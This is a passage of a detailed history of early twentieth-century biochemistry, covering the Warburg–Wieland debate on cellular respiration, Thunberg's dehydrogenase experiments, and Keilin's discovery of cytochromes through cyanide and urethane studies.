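Wieland concluded from these reactions that the catalyst activates the substrate, and the loosened hydrogen goes to any nearby substance that will accept it, such as quinone, methylene blue or oxygen. Oxygen is the usual acceptor in a breathing cell because it is plentiful and takes up hydrogen readily, and on this view it needs no activation. Activation of the food molecules alone would then explain how food can burn at 37 °C. He set out the theory at length in a review ten years later, *Über den Mechanismus der Oxydationsvorgänge* (1922), and again in *On the mechanism of oxidation* (1932), a short book in Yale's series of Silliman lectures.

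Wieland's theory located the essential step of respiration as directly as Warburg's did, but it assigned that step to the enzyme that removes hydrogen and required only that oxygen be present.

The claim had a consequence that an experimenter could look for. An oxygen molecule is a pair of atoms, and if it accepts two hydrogens without coming apart, the product is hydrogen peroxide. With RH₂ standing for any substrate that has two hydrogens to give,

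RH₂ + O₂ → R + H₂O₂

This is how indigo-white reacts with air. The older theory of Engler and Bach also involved peroxides, but there they formed when oxygen combined with a helper substance, and they then oxidized the food. In Wieland's theory, hydrogen peroxide was what remained of the oxygen after the food had been oxidized.

Hydrogen peroxide is poisonous, and tissues do not contain noticeable amounts of it. The enzyme catalase seemed to explain why. It destroys peroxide very fast:

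2 H₂O₂ → 2 H₂O + O₂

Nearly all cells that live in air contain catalase, and many bacteria that live without oxygen lack it, as one would expect if respiration constantly produces peroxide.

Wieland's theory also accounts for the amount of oxygen that cells take up. One molecule of glucose, together with six of water, yields 24 hydrogen atoms, which would turn 12 molecules of oxygen into 12 of hydrogen peroxide. Catalase would then break the peroxide down into 12 molecules of water and 6 of oxygen. The net uptake would be 6 molecules of oxygen, as the overall equation requires, so manometer readings would be the same as if the cell made water directly. If catalase were blocked, however, oxygen uptake should double and peroxide should accumulate.

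Catalase was weaker evidence for Wieland's theory than it seemed, because a cell would need the enzyme even if it made only a little peroxide in a side reaction and used nearly all its oxygen in other ways. And because catalase destroys peroxide, a failure to find peroxide in living tissue no longer counted against the theory. Testing the prediction that respiration produces peroxide therefore required an experiment with catalase inactivated.

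### From palladium to enzymes

Wieland still had to show that living things contain catalysts that behave like palladium. In 1913 he worked with the bacteria that turn alcohol into vinegar, which normally need air to do so. They still made acetic acid when he replaced the air with methylene blue or quinone.

The following year Wieland turned to a reaction in milk. In 1902 the Austrian chemist Franz Schardinger had noticed that fresh cow's milk removes the colour from methylene blue when warmed with formaldehyde, but boiled milk does not. Dairies could use the reaction to tell raw milk from heated milk, and the effect of boiling suggested that an enzyme was responsible. Wieland thought the reaction followed his scheme for aldehydes, with an enzyme in place of the metal. The aldehyde takes up water, the enzyme removes two hydrogen atoms from the hydrate, and the dye accepts them and loses its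 colour. Oxygen could accept the hydrogen in place of the dye.

An aldehyde can even serve as its own acceptor. In the Cannizzaro reaction, which chemists already knew from test tubes, two molecules of an aldehyde give one of acid and one of alcohol:

2 RCHO + H₂O → RCOOH + RCH₂OH

R stands for the rest of the molecule. One molecule, in its hydrated form, gives up hydrogen, and the other takes it up. Nothing in the reaction resembles an activation of oxygen. Wieland's laboratory was still studying the reaction in 1929–30, when Alexander Lawson worked there on the oxidation of aldehydes by animal tissue. Lawson reported this work in the second part of a thesis that opens with an unrelated study, *A Study of the Optical Activity of some Derivatives of Lactic Acid* (1930).

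### Thunberg's tubes

Wieland's examples were a few reactions in bacteria and milk. Torsten Thunberg, who had earlier measured the gas exchange of frog muscle, developed a way to test many substances on animal tissue without measuring gas.

Minced muscle contains many small molecules that can give up hydrogen, so the experimenter first washes the mince repeatedly to remove them, leaving the enzymes behind. The experimenter then puts a portion in a glass tube with a little methylene blue and the substance being tested, pumps out the air, because oxygen would turn the colourless form of the dye blue again, and places the tube in a warm water bath. If the tissue contains an enzyme that can take hydrogen from the substance, the hydrogen passes to the dye and the blue fades. The experimenter measures how long this takes, and a shorter time means a faster reaction.

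Thunberg (1933), in *Knowledge of the specificity of dehydrogenases*, described how he prepared one such enzyme. He washed 100 grams of minced horse meat until it was white, ground it with a phosphate solution, left it for half an hour and spun it in a centrifuge. The cloudy liquid on top contained the enzyme. The washing and grinding fluids contained boric acid to limit bacterial growth, and his results had varied without it.

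The substrate was succinic acid, whose salts are called succinates. The enzyme removes two hydrogens from neighbouring carbon atoms and leaves fumaric acid:

HOOC–CH₂–CH₂–COOH + methylene blue (blue) → HOOC–CH=CH–COOH + methylene blue·H₂ (colourless)

Neither oxygen nor water enters the molecule. In one run at 35 °C, tubes with only enzyme and dye were still blue after 60 minutes, while tubes that also contained succinate lost their colour in 3 minutes.

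Each tube held 0.3 millilitres of dye solution at one part in 30,000, or about a hundredth of a milligram of dye, with some three hundred molecules of succinate for every molecule of dye. The hydrogen needed to bleach all of the dye would have used up only about a third of a microlitre of oxygen, which is less than one millimetre on Warburg's manometer. The method could therefore detect weak enzyme activity clearly, but it gave little idea of how much hydrogen the tissue could move in an hour.

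The reaction also runs backwards. In *The Oxidative Mechanism in Animal Tissues* (1937), the Hungarian biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi describes mixing the enzyme with fumaric acid and the colourless form of the dye. The mixture turns blue because the dye gives its hydrogen to the fumaric acid. The enzyme only lowers the barrier between the two states, so the starting materials determine which way the hydrogen goes. Szent-Györgyi added that the substrate never releases free hydrogen and gives hydrogen up only when an acceptor is there to receive it.

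The breakdown of succinate also shows how oxygen from water gets into a food molecule in a real cell. Another enzyme, fumarase, adds water to fumaric acid to make malic acid, and a dehydrogenase then removes two hydrogens from the malic acid to give oxaloacetic acid. Wieland had proposed the same sequence for acetaldehyde, with water added before hydrogen is removed.

### How choosy the enzymes are

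Thunberg named the enzymes dehydrogenases and credited Wieland with discovering them. Living cells could bleach methylene blue using hydrogen from a range of substances. Otto lists succinate, malate, citrate and glutamate, and Szent-Györgyi worked on lactic acid. By 1935 Ogston and Green could compare eleven such hydrogen donors. Marjory Stephenson's laboratory in Cambridge applied methylene blue to resting bacteria, which are alive but not growing, and found the same kind of reaction as in animals, according to *A paean to the ineffable Marjory Stephenson*.

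Thunberg's tests of specificity ruled out the possibility that washed meat is simply a mild reducing mixture that bleaches dyes when almost anything organic is added. He tried about 50 organic acids and other substances on the succinate enzyme, and only one besides succinic acid worked. This was methylsuccinic acid, which differs from succinic acid by one small side group, and with it the dye took 15 minutes to fade, against 3 with succinate. He had larger relatives of succinic acid made to order, with two methyl groups, a methyl and an ethyl group, or two ethyl groups, and none had a distinct effect. He did not call the specificity absolute, pointing out that this is much easier to disprove than to prove because some untested substance might always work.

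Nobody had found methylsuccinic acid in animals, so the muscle was very unlikely to contain a special enzyme for it. The succinate enzyme must also have been acting on this similar molecule.

Other molecules that resemble succinic acid bind to the enzyme without reacting. Juda Quastel and his colleagues had found that malonic acid, which is one carbon atom shorter than succinic acid, inhibits the enzyme. Thunberg repeated the experiment with a series of acids that have an acid group at each end and differ in length. He put the same small dose of succinate in every tube and added a large dose of one of the other acids to some of the tubes.

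| Acid added to succinate | Carbon atoms | Minutes to loss of colour, succinate alone | Minutes with the acid added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxalic | 2 | 9 | 31 |
| Malonic | 3 | 11 | 360 |
| Glutaric | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Adipic | 6 | 11 | 18 |

Malonic acid is similar enough in shape to the four-carbon succinic acid to bind to the enzyme in its place. But malonic acid has only one carbon between its acid groups, so it has no pair of hydrogens on neighbouring carbons to lose, and no reaction follows. Thunberg concluded that binding a substance and activating its hydrogen are separate steps, and that the second is more selective. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tissue provides only a reactive surface.

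Malonic acid also made it possible to test whether hydrogen removal matters when tissue respires with oxygen instead of a dye. Szent-Györgyi added 4 milligrams of malonate to minced muscle in 4 millilitres of fluid, and oxygen uptake fell much as it does with cyanide. As with any poison, this doesn't show how much of respiration the poisoned part carries out, but it answers the suspicion that dehydrogenases matter only in washed muscle.

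### What takes the hydrogen in the cell

Warburg long doubted that bleaching methylene blue, a synthetic dye not naturally found in cells, reflected anything cells normally do. According to Otto, he changed his mind only in 1929, after experiments with rabbit red blood cells in E. S. Guzman Barron's laboratory in Baltimore. Others had accepted the evidence earlier or more easily. Schott (1933), in a thesis at Caltech, called Wieland's 1913 case for hydrogen activation quite convincing and said Thunberg had confirmed it.

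That judgement is fair for the part of the theory about the substrate. The reactions occur without oxygen, boiling destroys the catalyst in milk, the succinate enzyme is selective among closely related acids, and the product is the substrate minus two hydrogens. Together, these findings make a strong case that hydrogen removal is a real step that enzymes carry out.

Wieland's theory also held that oxygen then takes the hydrogen directly. Thunberg's tube experiments could not test this because he had pumped the oxygen out. Experiments in which oxygen did replace the dye, as with milk, show that some of these enzymes can use oxygen, but not that oxygen is the acceptor in an ordinary respiring cell. The enzymes act on specific substrates but can pass hydrogen to many acceptors, so they are convenient to study with dyes, but a reaction with a dye is very weak evidence about the natural acceptor.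 Any substance in the cell that readily accepts hydrogen could stand between the enzyme and the oxygen, and there might be several.

Szent-Györgyi's early work was on lactic acid, then thought to be the main fuel of muscle. He found that, with its dehydrogenase present, lactic acid readily gave up hydrogen to dyes but gave none to oxygen.

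## Cyanide and methylene blue: the experiments on which the two theories parted

Succinic acid was a better substance than lactic acid for deciding between Warburg and Wieland, because the hydrogen of lactic acid went only to dyes. Washed muscle oxidizes succinic acid readily in air, as Thunberg first noticed in 1909, and just as readily with methylene blue in an airless tube. An experimenter could therefore keep the tissue and the substrate the same and change only the acceptor.

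Thunberg had noticed that traces of cyanide strongly slowed the oxidation of succinic acid by oxygen but had no apparent effect on its oxidation by methylene blue. Warburg took this as proof that the normal reaction needs activated oxygen. Wieland took it as confirmation that tissue can oxidize succinic acid without any oxygen, activated or not. The observation fits both interpretations, so it could not settle the dispute by itself.

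### What cyanide blocks

In 1924 two physiologists, Alfred Fleisch and Albert Szent-Györgyi, tried the missing combination and put cyanide, methylene blue and oxygen together in one vessel.

Both used minced muscle and succinic acid. Washed mince hardly respires by itself, so when the experimenter adds succinic acid, nearly all the oxygen consumed goes into converting the acid to fumaric acid. This reaction gives off no carbon dioxide that could disturb a gas measurement. The enzyme's activity varies a good deal from one animal to the next, so results from a poisoned portion are meaningful only when compared with those from an untreated portion of the same mince.

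| Oxygen | Cyanide | Methylene blue | Washed muscle with succinic acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | none | none | takes up oxygen quickly |
| present | added | none | almost stops taking up oxygen |
| absent | none | added | bleaches the dye |
| absent | added | added | still bleaches the dye |
| present | added | added | takes up oxygen again |

With all three present, the dehydrogenase passes hydrogen from succinic acid to the dye, and the colourless dye then reacts with oxygen by itself, without an enzyme:

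succinic acid + dye → fumaric acid + dye·H₂

dye·H₂ + O₂ → dye + H₂O₂

The blue dye can then take up hydrogen again, so a small amount can carry a lot of hydrogen to oxygen. For ten micrograms of methylene blue to account for 100 microlitres of oxygen, each dye molecule would have to be reduced and reoxidised about 140 times.

Cyanide therefore doesn't stop the removal of hydrogen, but blocks a step between that removal and oxygen. This is a problem for both theories. If iron had to attack succinic acid directly, disabling the iron should have protected the acid from oxidation, but it did not. Wieland, however, held that hydrogen loosened by an enzyme goes to any available acceptor, including oxygen. In the poisoned muscle the enzyme was working and oxygen was plentiful, yet the hydrogen did not reach the oxygen until a dye was added.

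Szent-Györgyi also studied paraphenylenediamine, a synthetic amine that tissue oxidizes with oxygen. Cyanide stops this reaction, and no dehydrogenase (hydrogen-removing enzyme) takes part in it. By contrast, the reaction of succinic acid with methylene blue needs a dehydrogenase but not the cyanide-sensitive part of respiration.

These experiments do not show how many steps cyanide cuts off. The results in the table would be the same whether the dehydrogenase and oxygen were linked by one iron enzyme or by a series of carriers ending in that enzyme.

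In 1927 the Russian biochemists Bach and Michlin raised the one serious objection to this conclusion. They suggested that muscle contains two separate enzymes for succinic acid, one that uses oxygen and is sensitive to cyanide, and another that uses dyes and is not. The table would then describe two unconnected reactions. Fischer, and separately Hahn and Haarmann, answered by analysing the products, which were the same with either acceptor. In Fischer's experiments they were 25 to 30 per cent fumaric acid and 70 to 75 per cent malic acid.

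The matching proportions of fumaric and malic acid are weaker evidence for a single enzyme than they seem. Muscle also contains fumarase, which turns either acid into a mixture of about one part fumaric to three parts malic, so the proportions would be the same whichever enzyme had made the fumaric acid. Wieland and his co-worker Frage compared the rates of the two reactions in 1929 and also concluded that a single enzyme was at work. Malonic acid probably provides the strongest evidence, since it stops both the bleaching of the dye and the uptake of oxygen. Two unrelated enzymes could both be inhibited by malonic acid, but that would be a coincidence.

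### Whether bleaching a dye counts as respiration

Warburg also replied that the dye experiments had nothing to do with respiration. No cell contains methylene blue, and the muscle in the tubes was dead, minced and washed. He argued that its reaction with a synthetic dye could not be compared with what a living cell does with oxygen.

Thunberg's test had two weaknesses on this point. A dye is a poor guide to the natural acceptor, and the tubes held too little dye to show whether the enzymes were fast enough to matter in respiration.

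Szent-Györgyi's laboratory later dealt with both difficulties. Muscle given succinic acid takes up more oxygen than it ever uses in ordinary respiration, so the succinate enzyme is not a minor one that happens to bleach dyes. His colleague Ilona Banga replaced the dye with oxaloacetic acid, which muscle contains naturally. Minced muscle added hydrogen to it at two or three times the rate respiration requires. She also showed that this was the same hydrogen the tissue otherwise burns with oxygen.

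Warburg could less easily complain about damaged tissue, because he had used broken sea-urchin eggs in his own iron experiments. In his defence, he had described the unfertilized egg as an exception in 1914, and many other cells, possibly including muscle, do need their structure to respire at full speed.

Warburg needed to see methylene blue act in whole cells, and mammalian red blood cells made this possible. They have no nuclei or mitochondria and use hardly any oxygen. When George Harrop and E. S. Guzman Barron added methylene blue to intact red cells in Baltimore in the late 1920s, the cells began to take up oxygen and burn sugar.

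These experiments changed Warburg's mind about the dye, but not immediately about Wieland. At first he again explained the results by the action of iron. Methylene blue turns some of the cell's haemoglobin into methaemoglobin, in which the iron is trivalent, and he supposed that this iron then oxidized the sugar. Further work on red cells led him to hydrogen-carrying enzymes and coenzymes that contain no iron, so he came to Wieland's side by following up his own objection to it.

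### Hydrogen peroxide and catalase

Wieland predicted that respiration turns oxygen into hydrogen peroxide. Testing this required cells without active catalase, because catalase breaks down peroxide. Cyanide disables catalase, but in most cells it also stops respiration, so the predicted peroxide would not form even if Wieland was right.

Some cells have no catalase. In 1922 James McLeod and John Gordon reported that pneumococci, the bacteria that cause a common form of pneumonia, lack the enzyme and produce peroxide. Around 1931 Alfred Bertho and Heinrich Glück, working in Wieland's laboratory, measured how much peroxide is made by lactic acid bacteria, which also lack catalase. Most of the oxygen these bacteria took up reappeared as peroxide, and cyanide does not stop their oxygen uptake.

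The milk enzyme that catalyzes Schardinger's reaction also produces peroxide when it uses oxygen instead of a dye. Wieland's equation is therefore correct for these cases.

The result from lactic acid bacteria may not hold for muscle, yeast or liver. These bacteria live mostly by fermentation and lack the iron enzyme that Warburg was studying, so a result from them cannot show how cells with the enzyme use oxygen.

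Wieland explained cyanide's effect on ordinary cells by proposing that it acts on catalase and not on respiration itself. With catalase disabled, peroxide accumulates and damages the dehydrogenase, and oxygen uptake stops. With methylene blue in an airless tube, no peroxide forms, so cyanide does no harm. This explanation accounts for all of Thunberg's observations without requiring that oxygen be activated.

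The proposal was chemically reasonable. Cyanide strongly inhibits catalase, and in 1925 Malcolm Dixon in Cambridge found that the milk enzyme is inactivated by the peroxide it makes and that added catalase protects it. The quantities are plausible too. Liver uses roughly 10 microlitres of oxygen per milligram of dry tissue per hour. If all of that became peroxide and none escaped or broke down, its concentration in the cell water would reach about a tenth of a mole per litre within the hour, which is more than enough to inactivate enzymes.

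The 1924 experiment, in which cyanide, methylene blue and oxygen were all present, contradicts Wieland's proposal. The colourless dye makes peroxide when it reacts with oxygen, and the cyanide has disabled the catalase that would remove it. By Wieland's account, inhibition should be greatest in this mixture, yet oxygen uptake recovers. Wieland could have answered that the dye makes its peroxide in the fluid, away from the enzyme, but minced and washed muscle has little to keep the two apart.

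The doses are also evidence against him. In 1911 Warburg had found that 0.05 millimoles of cyanide per litre cut respiration in goose red cells by 30 to 57 per cent, and 0.1 millimoles cut it by 75 to 80 per cent. He saw no sign of a threshold for his inhibitors, since lower doses still caused some inhibition until the effect was too small to measure. But red cells have far more catalase than they need to deal with the peroxide, so respiration should not fall until cyanide has disabled nearly all of it. Carbon monoxide is further evidence against him, because it stops yeast from respiring but has little effect on catalase.

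In 1930 Karl Zeile showed that catalase is a haem enzyme, which explains why cyanide inhibits it. Sensitivity to cyanide could therefore never have distinguished Wieland's explanation from Warburg's, because both men were proposing that cyanide binds iron, though in different enzymes.

The question of peroxide in ordinary respiration stayed open for some time. Oppenheimer and Stern (1939), in *Biological Oxidation*, a monograph that set out to unite the two theories, still had hydrogen reach oxygen by way of peroxide, which catalase or a further addition of hydrogen then turned into water. Szent-Györgyi thought that Warburg's enzyme brought all four of oxygen's valencies into action and so avoided peroxide. He was right. The enzyme delivers four electrons to each oxygen molecule before letting it go:

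O₂ + 4 H⁺ + 4 e⁻ → 2 H₂O

### Traces of iron

Warburg suspected that iron was present in Wieland's experiments. Palladium black, like other chemical preparations, contains impurities. If traces of iron can drive a cell's respiration, traces in the palladium might explain why it could oxidize alcohol, and traces in a tissue extract might explain the oxidizing power of Wieland's enzymes.

The suggestion that the palladium contained traces of iron was difficult to refute by analysis. If the proportion of iron matched Warburg's estimate for enzyme iron in the cell, ten milligrams of palladium would contain one nanogram, thousands of times less than the amounts he had measured in sea-urchin eggs. Chemists of the 1920s could not show that all the iron was gone, however often they purified the metal.

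Wieland had run the palladium reactions without air, so there was no oxygen for an iron impurity to activate. In the experiments without a dye, the palladium absorbed the hydrogen. Palladium can hold several hundred times its own volume of hydrogen. A nanogram of iron might have sped up the reaction, but it could not have stored the hydrogen.

Warburg's own figures also count against the idea. The dose of simple iron salt that sped up respiration in his egg fluid contained about eight thousand times as much iron as the nanogram. Iron is so active in the respiratory enzyme because of the haem and protein around it, and an iron impurity in a metal powder has neither.

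The case of Wieland's enzymes was less clear, because they came from cells and all cells contain iron. The usual test for iron was cyanide. If it stopped an enzyme, Warburg inferred that iron was involved, and if it did not, his opponents inferred that iron was absent. In 1925 Dixon and Sylva Thurlow found that cyanide did not stop the milk enzyme and described it as an oxidation system independent of iron.

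Cyanide is not a reliable test for iron. It also binds copper and palladium, so a reaction that it stops may depend on another metal. In the 1950s biochemists found iron that cyanide does not readily attack, bound to sulphur without haem, in the milk enzyme and in succinate dehydrogenase. Warburg was therefore right that some of Wieland's enzymes contain iron, but this iron passes electrons along inside the enzyme and does not activate oxygen. It would not have supported his claim that food can be oxidized only by way of the *Atmungsferment*.

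### What each method could register

The dispute lasted so long partly because the two sides measured different things. Warburg measured oxygen uptake, in intact cells whenever he could. He chose poisons that bind iron and compared portions of the same cells with and without them. Both portions had the same food and the same enzymes to prepare it, so any difference in uptake was due to the poison.

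In his 1911 work with goose cells, Warburg needed a sample that had used no oxygen to serve as his zero. He poisoned it with cyanide at once so that it would not respire while he took the reading. This was a proper way to measure oxygen use, but it treated a poisoned cell as one in which nothing was happening. The methylene blue experiments showed that the dehydrogenases in such a cell could still work.

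Thunberg's tubes had the opposite limitation, since he had to pump out the oxygen and so could not observe any step that uses it. Cyanide had no effect in these tubes because the part of the system it poisons is inactive without oxygen. Researchers could therefore reasonably conclude that cyanide was irrelevant to biological oxidation if they worked only with dyes, or that it abolished such oxidation if they worked only with a manometer.

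A manometer can detect a poisoned dehydrogenase, as the malonic acid experiments showed, but one cannot tell from the reading which end of the process has failed. Fleisch and Szent-Györgyi got further by adding methylene blue to a vessel that also contained oxygen. The dye replaced whatever cyanide had disabled, so oxygen uptake then depended only on the step that removes hydrogen.

The facts that Warburg and Wieland each reported in support of his own theory have mostly stood. The experiments contradicted Warburg's claims that iron was the only essential catalyst and that the dye reactions were irrelevant, and Wieland's claims that oxygen needs no catalyst of its own and that all respiration makes peroxide. Each man had good evidence for one enzyme but very little evidence that no other was needed.

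### Early proposals to combine the two

In 1924 Fleisch concluded that the muscle system that oxidizes succinic acid contains a dehydrogenase, which can pass hydrogen to methylene blue but to oxygen only if the oxygen has been activated. Szent-Györgyi reached the same view that year and made it a general scheme for respiration, in which activated oxygen oxidizes activated hydrogen. In this scheme, Warburg's and Wieland's theories describe two parts of the same process.

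This did not end the argument. Oppenheimer and Stern thought the greatest obstacle was Wieland's belief that his enzymes are selective about the substrate but not the acceptor. If activated hydrogen can pass to any acceptor, including oxygen, an oxygen-activating enzyme is unnecessary. The evidence against this belief came largely from Wieland's own school. Bertho and others found that dehydrogenases are also selective about acceptors, and that only those with an affinity for oxygen can pass hydrogen to it. This finding allowed for Warburg's claim that only certain catalysts can complete the oxidation.

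Warburg also moved closer to Wieland's position. By 1931 he had worked with Walter Christian on how cells prepare their fuel, and he described this preparation as a splitting of the food comparable to fermentation. He accepted that it corresponded to what Wieland and Thunberg called hydrogen activation, but he kept his own terms and wrote of a "splitting ferment" working together with the oxygen-transferring one.

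Szent-Györgyi had reason to think that two enzymes were not enough. In 1934 Gözsy and Szent-Györgyi recalled that experiments from about 1925 had already pointed to a coenzyme that carried hydrogen from the dehydrogenases towards the oxygen-activating system. Muscle had to have some such carrier to burn lactic acid, because the dehydrogenase for lactic acid passes no hydrogen to oxygen.

A year later, Annau, Banga and colleagues (1935) took the combined picture as their starting point in *Über die Bedeutung der Fumarsäure für die tierische Gewebsatmung*, a set of papers on fumaric acid from Szent-Györgyi's laboratory. They held that the main respiration of animal tissue rests on two large catalytic systems, one that activates oxygen and one that activates the food. They credited the first to Warburg and the second to Wieland, and placed Keilin's cytochrome between the two systems. Carl Oppenheimer,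 who had published a large handbook of enzymes in 1926, thought such a synthesis would have been very difficult then. He found it feasible in 1937, partly because Warburg, Wieland and their co-workers had by then altered their own theories.

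## Keilin's cytochromes: carriers between the two ends

The parasitologist David Keilin discovered the cytochrome that Annau, Banga and colleagues placed between Warburg's system and Wieland's. He found it around 1924 while studying a fly whose larvae live in the stomachs of horses, and he spent the next six years working out what it does.

### A pigment in a fly larva

Keilin came from a Polish family and grew up in Warsaw. According to the obituary *David Keilin, 1887-1963* (1965), asthma kept him from studying medicine. He became a zoologist by chance, after he took shelter from rain in a Paris building, heard Maurice Caullery lecturing, and ended up working in his laboratory. Keilin found that the cluster fly lives inside earthworms as a larva, and that the larva doesn't grow until it breaks through the front of the worm and can take in air. He became interested in how parasites get their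 oxygen, and he kept working on the question after he moved to Cambridge in 1915.

The horse bot-fly was an extreme case. Its larva fastens itself to the wall of the horse's stomach for seven months or more, and its only oxygen comes from the air bubbles that the horse swallows with its food. Some of its cells contain haemoglobin, which stores oxygen between bubbles. Keilin wanted to know whether the larva makes this haemoglobin or takes it from the horse, so he examined its spectrum. (The larva makes its own. Keilin and Y. L. Wang later purified it and found two haems per molecule, where horse haemoglobin has four.)

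Alongside the haemoglobin he saw a second pigment. Haemoglobin has two clear bands when it carries oxygen and only a faint, blurred one when it doesn't. The new pigment instead had strong bands when reduced, and they almost disappeared when he oxidized it. He soon found the same pigment in other animals, bacteria, yeast and plants, most of which contain no haemoglobin.

### MacMunn's forgotten pigments

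Charles MacMunn, a physician in Wolverhampton, had seen these bands forty years earlier. He reported them in 1884 and published a long paper two years later, *Researches on Myohaematin and the Histohaematins*. Myohaematin was his name for the pigment in muscle, and histohaematins his name for similar pigments in other tissues. He squeezed fresh tissue to a suitable thickness and examined it through a microscope, a method that *researches on, 4* (2013) quotes in a note on one of his plates. He often checked the same specimen with a larger spectroscope. He found the pigments in both vertebrates and invertebrates. According to *Direct Electron Transfer of Enzymes Facilitated by Cytochromes*, he noticed that the bands were visible only in the reduced state and inferred that the pigments take part in respiration.

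Felix Hoppe-Seyler, who had his own theory of how cells activate oxygen, disagreed and in 1890 attributed MacMunn's spectra to haemoglobin. The objection was sensible, because muscle contains a lot of red pigment, and chemists knew that treating haemoglobin with alkali and a reducing agent produces haemochromogen, which has two sharp bands in the green part of the spectrum. Squeezed, dying tissue might produce something similar. MacMunn's best evidence against this was that he had found the bands in insects and molluscs, many of which have no haemoglobin. He replied the same year with a two-page note in Hoppe-Seyler's own journal, but Hoppe-Seyler had far more authority. The Nobel laureate Hartmut Michel said in a Lindau lecture that research on the pigments then stopped for more than twenty years. MacMunn died in 1911.

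Keilin gave MacMunn full credit in his first paper, *On cytochrome, a respiratory pigment, common to animals, yeast, and higher plants* (1925). Joseph Barcroft, whose manometer Warburg had adapted, refereed it for the Royal Society and recommended publishing it in full (*Referee's report by Joseph Barcroft*, 1925). Bendall (2004), in *The unfinished story of cytochrome f*, explains that Keilin chose a new name mainly because the pigment was more widespread and more important than even MacMunn had supposed. "Cytochrome" means "cell pigment", and Keilin intended it as a temporary name until chemists had worked out what the pigment was made of.

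### Seeing bands in living tissue

A prism spreads white light into a strip of colours from red to violet. If the light first passes through a pigment, the pigment absorbs some wavelengths more than others, leaving dark stripes called absorption bands. Their positions depend on the pigment's structure, so they can identify it even in a mixture.

Keilin used a microspectroscope, a small prism device that replaces the eyepiece of an ordinary microscope. It was crude even for 1924, which turned out to be an advantage. Its prism spreads the colours very little, so a band ten or fifteen nanometres wide looks like a thin dark line. A prism that spread them more would stretch the band into a vague shadow that the eye easily misses. The device also works on cloudy samples, because cells scatter light of every colour to a similar extent, which dims the whole strip but leaves the dark lines in place.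 Keilin later said that with a good spectrophotometer, which measures absorption one wavelength at a time, he would probably have taken a much less fruitful path. However, a microspectroscope gives hardly any quantitative information. Even locating a band to the nearest nanometre was optimistic, according to Bendall, and Keilin measured band positions with a different instrument, about ten times as accurate.

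The best material was insect flight muscle, and Keilin particularly liked the thoracic muscles of bees. Mitochondria make up 30 to 40 per cent of such a muscle cell, according to *Cytochrome c Oxidase at Full Thrust* (Mesquita, Gaviraghi and colleagues, 2021), and a honeybee's mitochondria respire four to six times as fast as the same volume of a mammal's. A thin piece of bee muscle therefore contains enough pigment to give dark bands. Baker's yeast was nearly as good and much easier to get.

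In both, Keilin saw four bands, which he lettered from the red end of the spectrum. The first three positions below are the rounded figures in *Crossed and Linked Histories of Tetrapyrrolic Macrocycles*.

| Band | Position (nanometres) | Colour absorbed | Keilin's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 605 | orange | main band of cytochrome a |
| b | about 565 | yellow-green | main band of cytochrome b |
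| c | 550 | green | main band of cytochrome c |
| d | about 520 | green | weaker bands of all three, run together |

A reduced haem compound of this type has two bands in the visible range, a strong one and a weaker one at a shorter wavelength. Three such compounds should give six bands, but Keilin saw four because the three weaker bands lie so close together that they merge.

Keilin had several reasons to think there were three pigments. The relative strength of bands a, b and c varied from one organism to another, which would not happen if they all belonged to one substance. The bands also responded differently to some treatments, and component c came out of yeast cells fairly easily, whereas a and b stayed behind. Keilin purified c with Robert Hill, a young biochemist who had displayed brightly coloured metal compounds at the opening of the new biochemistry building in 1924. The display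 seems to have interested only Keilin. All three components turned out to be haem iron bound to a protein, but they differed in both the protein and the ring around the iron.

The bands appear and disappear because the colour comes mostly from the electrons of the ring, which the charge on the iron affects. When the iron is bivalent, the ring of a cytochrome absorbs strongly over a narrow range. When it is trivalent, the iron is short of an electron and disturbs those of the ring, so the absorption is weaker and more spread out. At 550 nanometres, for example, reduced cytochrome c absorbs about three times as strongly as the oxidized form. The oxidized pigment is still coloured but has no visible narrow band. A dark band therefore means that most of the pigment is carrying an electron, and it disappears once most of the pigment has given that electron away.

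### Yeast shaken with air

Keilin noticed the pigment's most important property while looking at yeast. A suspension he had just shaken showed no bands, but all four appeared as he watched. He repeated this many times, and each time the bands disappeared when he shook the yeast with air and returned within seconds when he let it stand.

Respiration would explain the timing. If each millilitre of the suspension contains 50 milligrams of yeast by dry weight, and each milligram takes up 40 microlitres of oxygen an hour, the yeast in that millilitre uses about half a microlitre of oxygen per second. Water saturated with air holds only about 6 microlitres of oxygen per millilitre, so the yeast uses it up in roughly ten seconds. The cells keep supplying electrons from their food, but the electrons can no longer reach oxygen, so they collect on the cytochrome.

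Keilin also saw the change in a living animal by using a microspectroscope to examine light passing through the flight muscles of a wax moth. The bands were faint while the moth rested and darkened when it struggled to beat its wings. During this effort, electrons were evidently reaching the pigment faster than oxygen could remove them.

Nobody had watched a step of respiration in an intact cell before. The observation answered one of Warburg's complaints about methylene blue, because cytochrome occurs naturally in cells and Keilin could observe it without mincing or washing tissue. But a pigment could change colour with the oxygen supply without taking part in respiration. To find out what role cytochrome played, Keilin blocked respiration in two ways.

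### Cyanide and urethane

With cyanide in the yeast, shaking with air no longer removed the bands, because the cytochrome stayed reduced even with plenty of oxygen. Urethane, one of the anaesthetics Warburg had used on goose blood cells, mainly had the opposite effect. Shaking removed the bands as usual, but those of a and c then returned very slowly or not at all, because these cytochromes stayed oxidized.

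Both substances cut oxygen uptake, so a manometer gives much the same reading for either. The difference in colour follows from a small calculation. Let *r* be the fraction of the cytochrome that is reduced. Electrons arrive from the food at a rate *k*₁(1 − *r*), since only oxidized cytochrome can accept them, and leave towards oxygen at a rate *k*₂*r*. When the two rates balance,

*r* = *k*₁ / (*k*₁ + *k*₂)

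Suppose that in well-aired yeast *k*₂ is nine times *k*₁. Then a tenth of the cytochrome is reduced and the bands are faint. If a poison cuts *k*₂ to a hundredth of its value, *r* rises to 92 per cent and electron flow falls to about 9 per cent of normal. If a different poison instead cuts *k*₁ to a tenth of its value, *r* falls to 1 per cent and the flow is about 11 per cent of normal. The two poisoned samples take up oxygen at nearly the same low rate, but the first has dark bands and the second has none.

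Cyanide therefore acts on the oxygen side of cytochrome, and urethane acts on the food side of at least cytochromes a and c. Since a and c fill with electrons under cyanide and lose them under urethane, they must lie between the two blocked steps.

Cyanide also couldn't be acting on the cytochromes themselves, because it would have kept their iron trivalent and they would have shown no bands. It had to be acting on another iron compound further along. Warburg had said this about the *Atmungsferment*, but he had not allowed for a series of other iron compounds that pass electrons to it.

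The cyanide result also counts against Wieland's idea that the poison works indirectly, by letting peroxide damage the dehydrogenases. If the dehydrogenases were damaged, the cytochrome would receive no electrons from food and would stay oxidized in air, as it does with urethane. With cyanide it stayed reduced, so the dehydrogenases were still delivering electrons to it.

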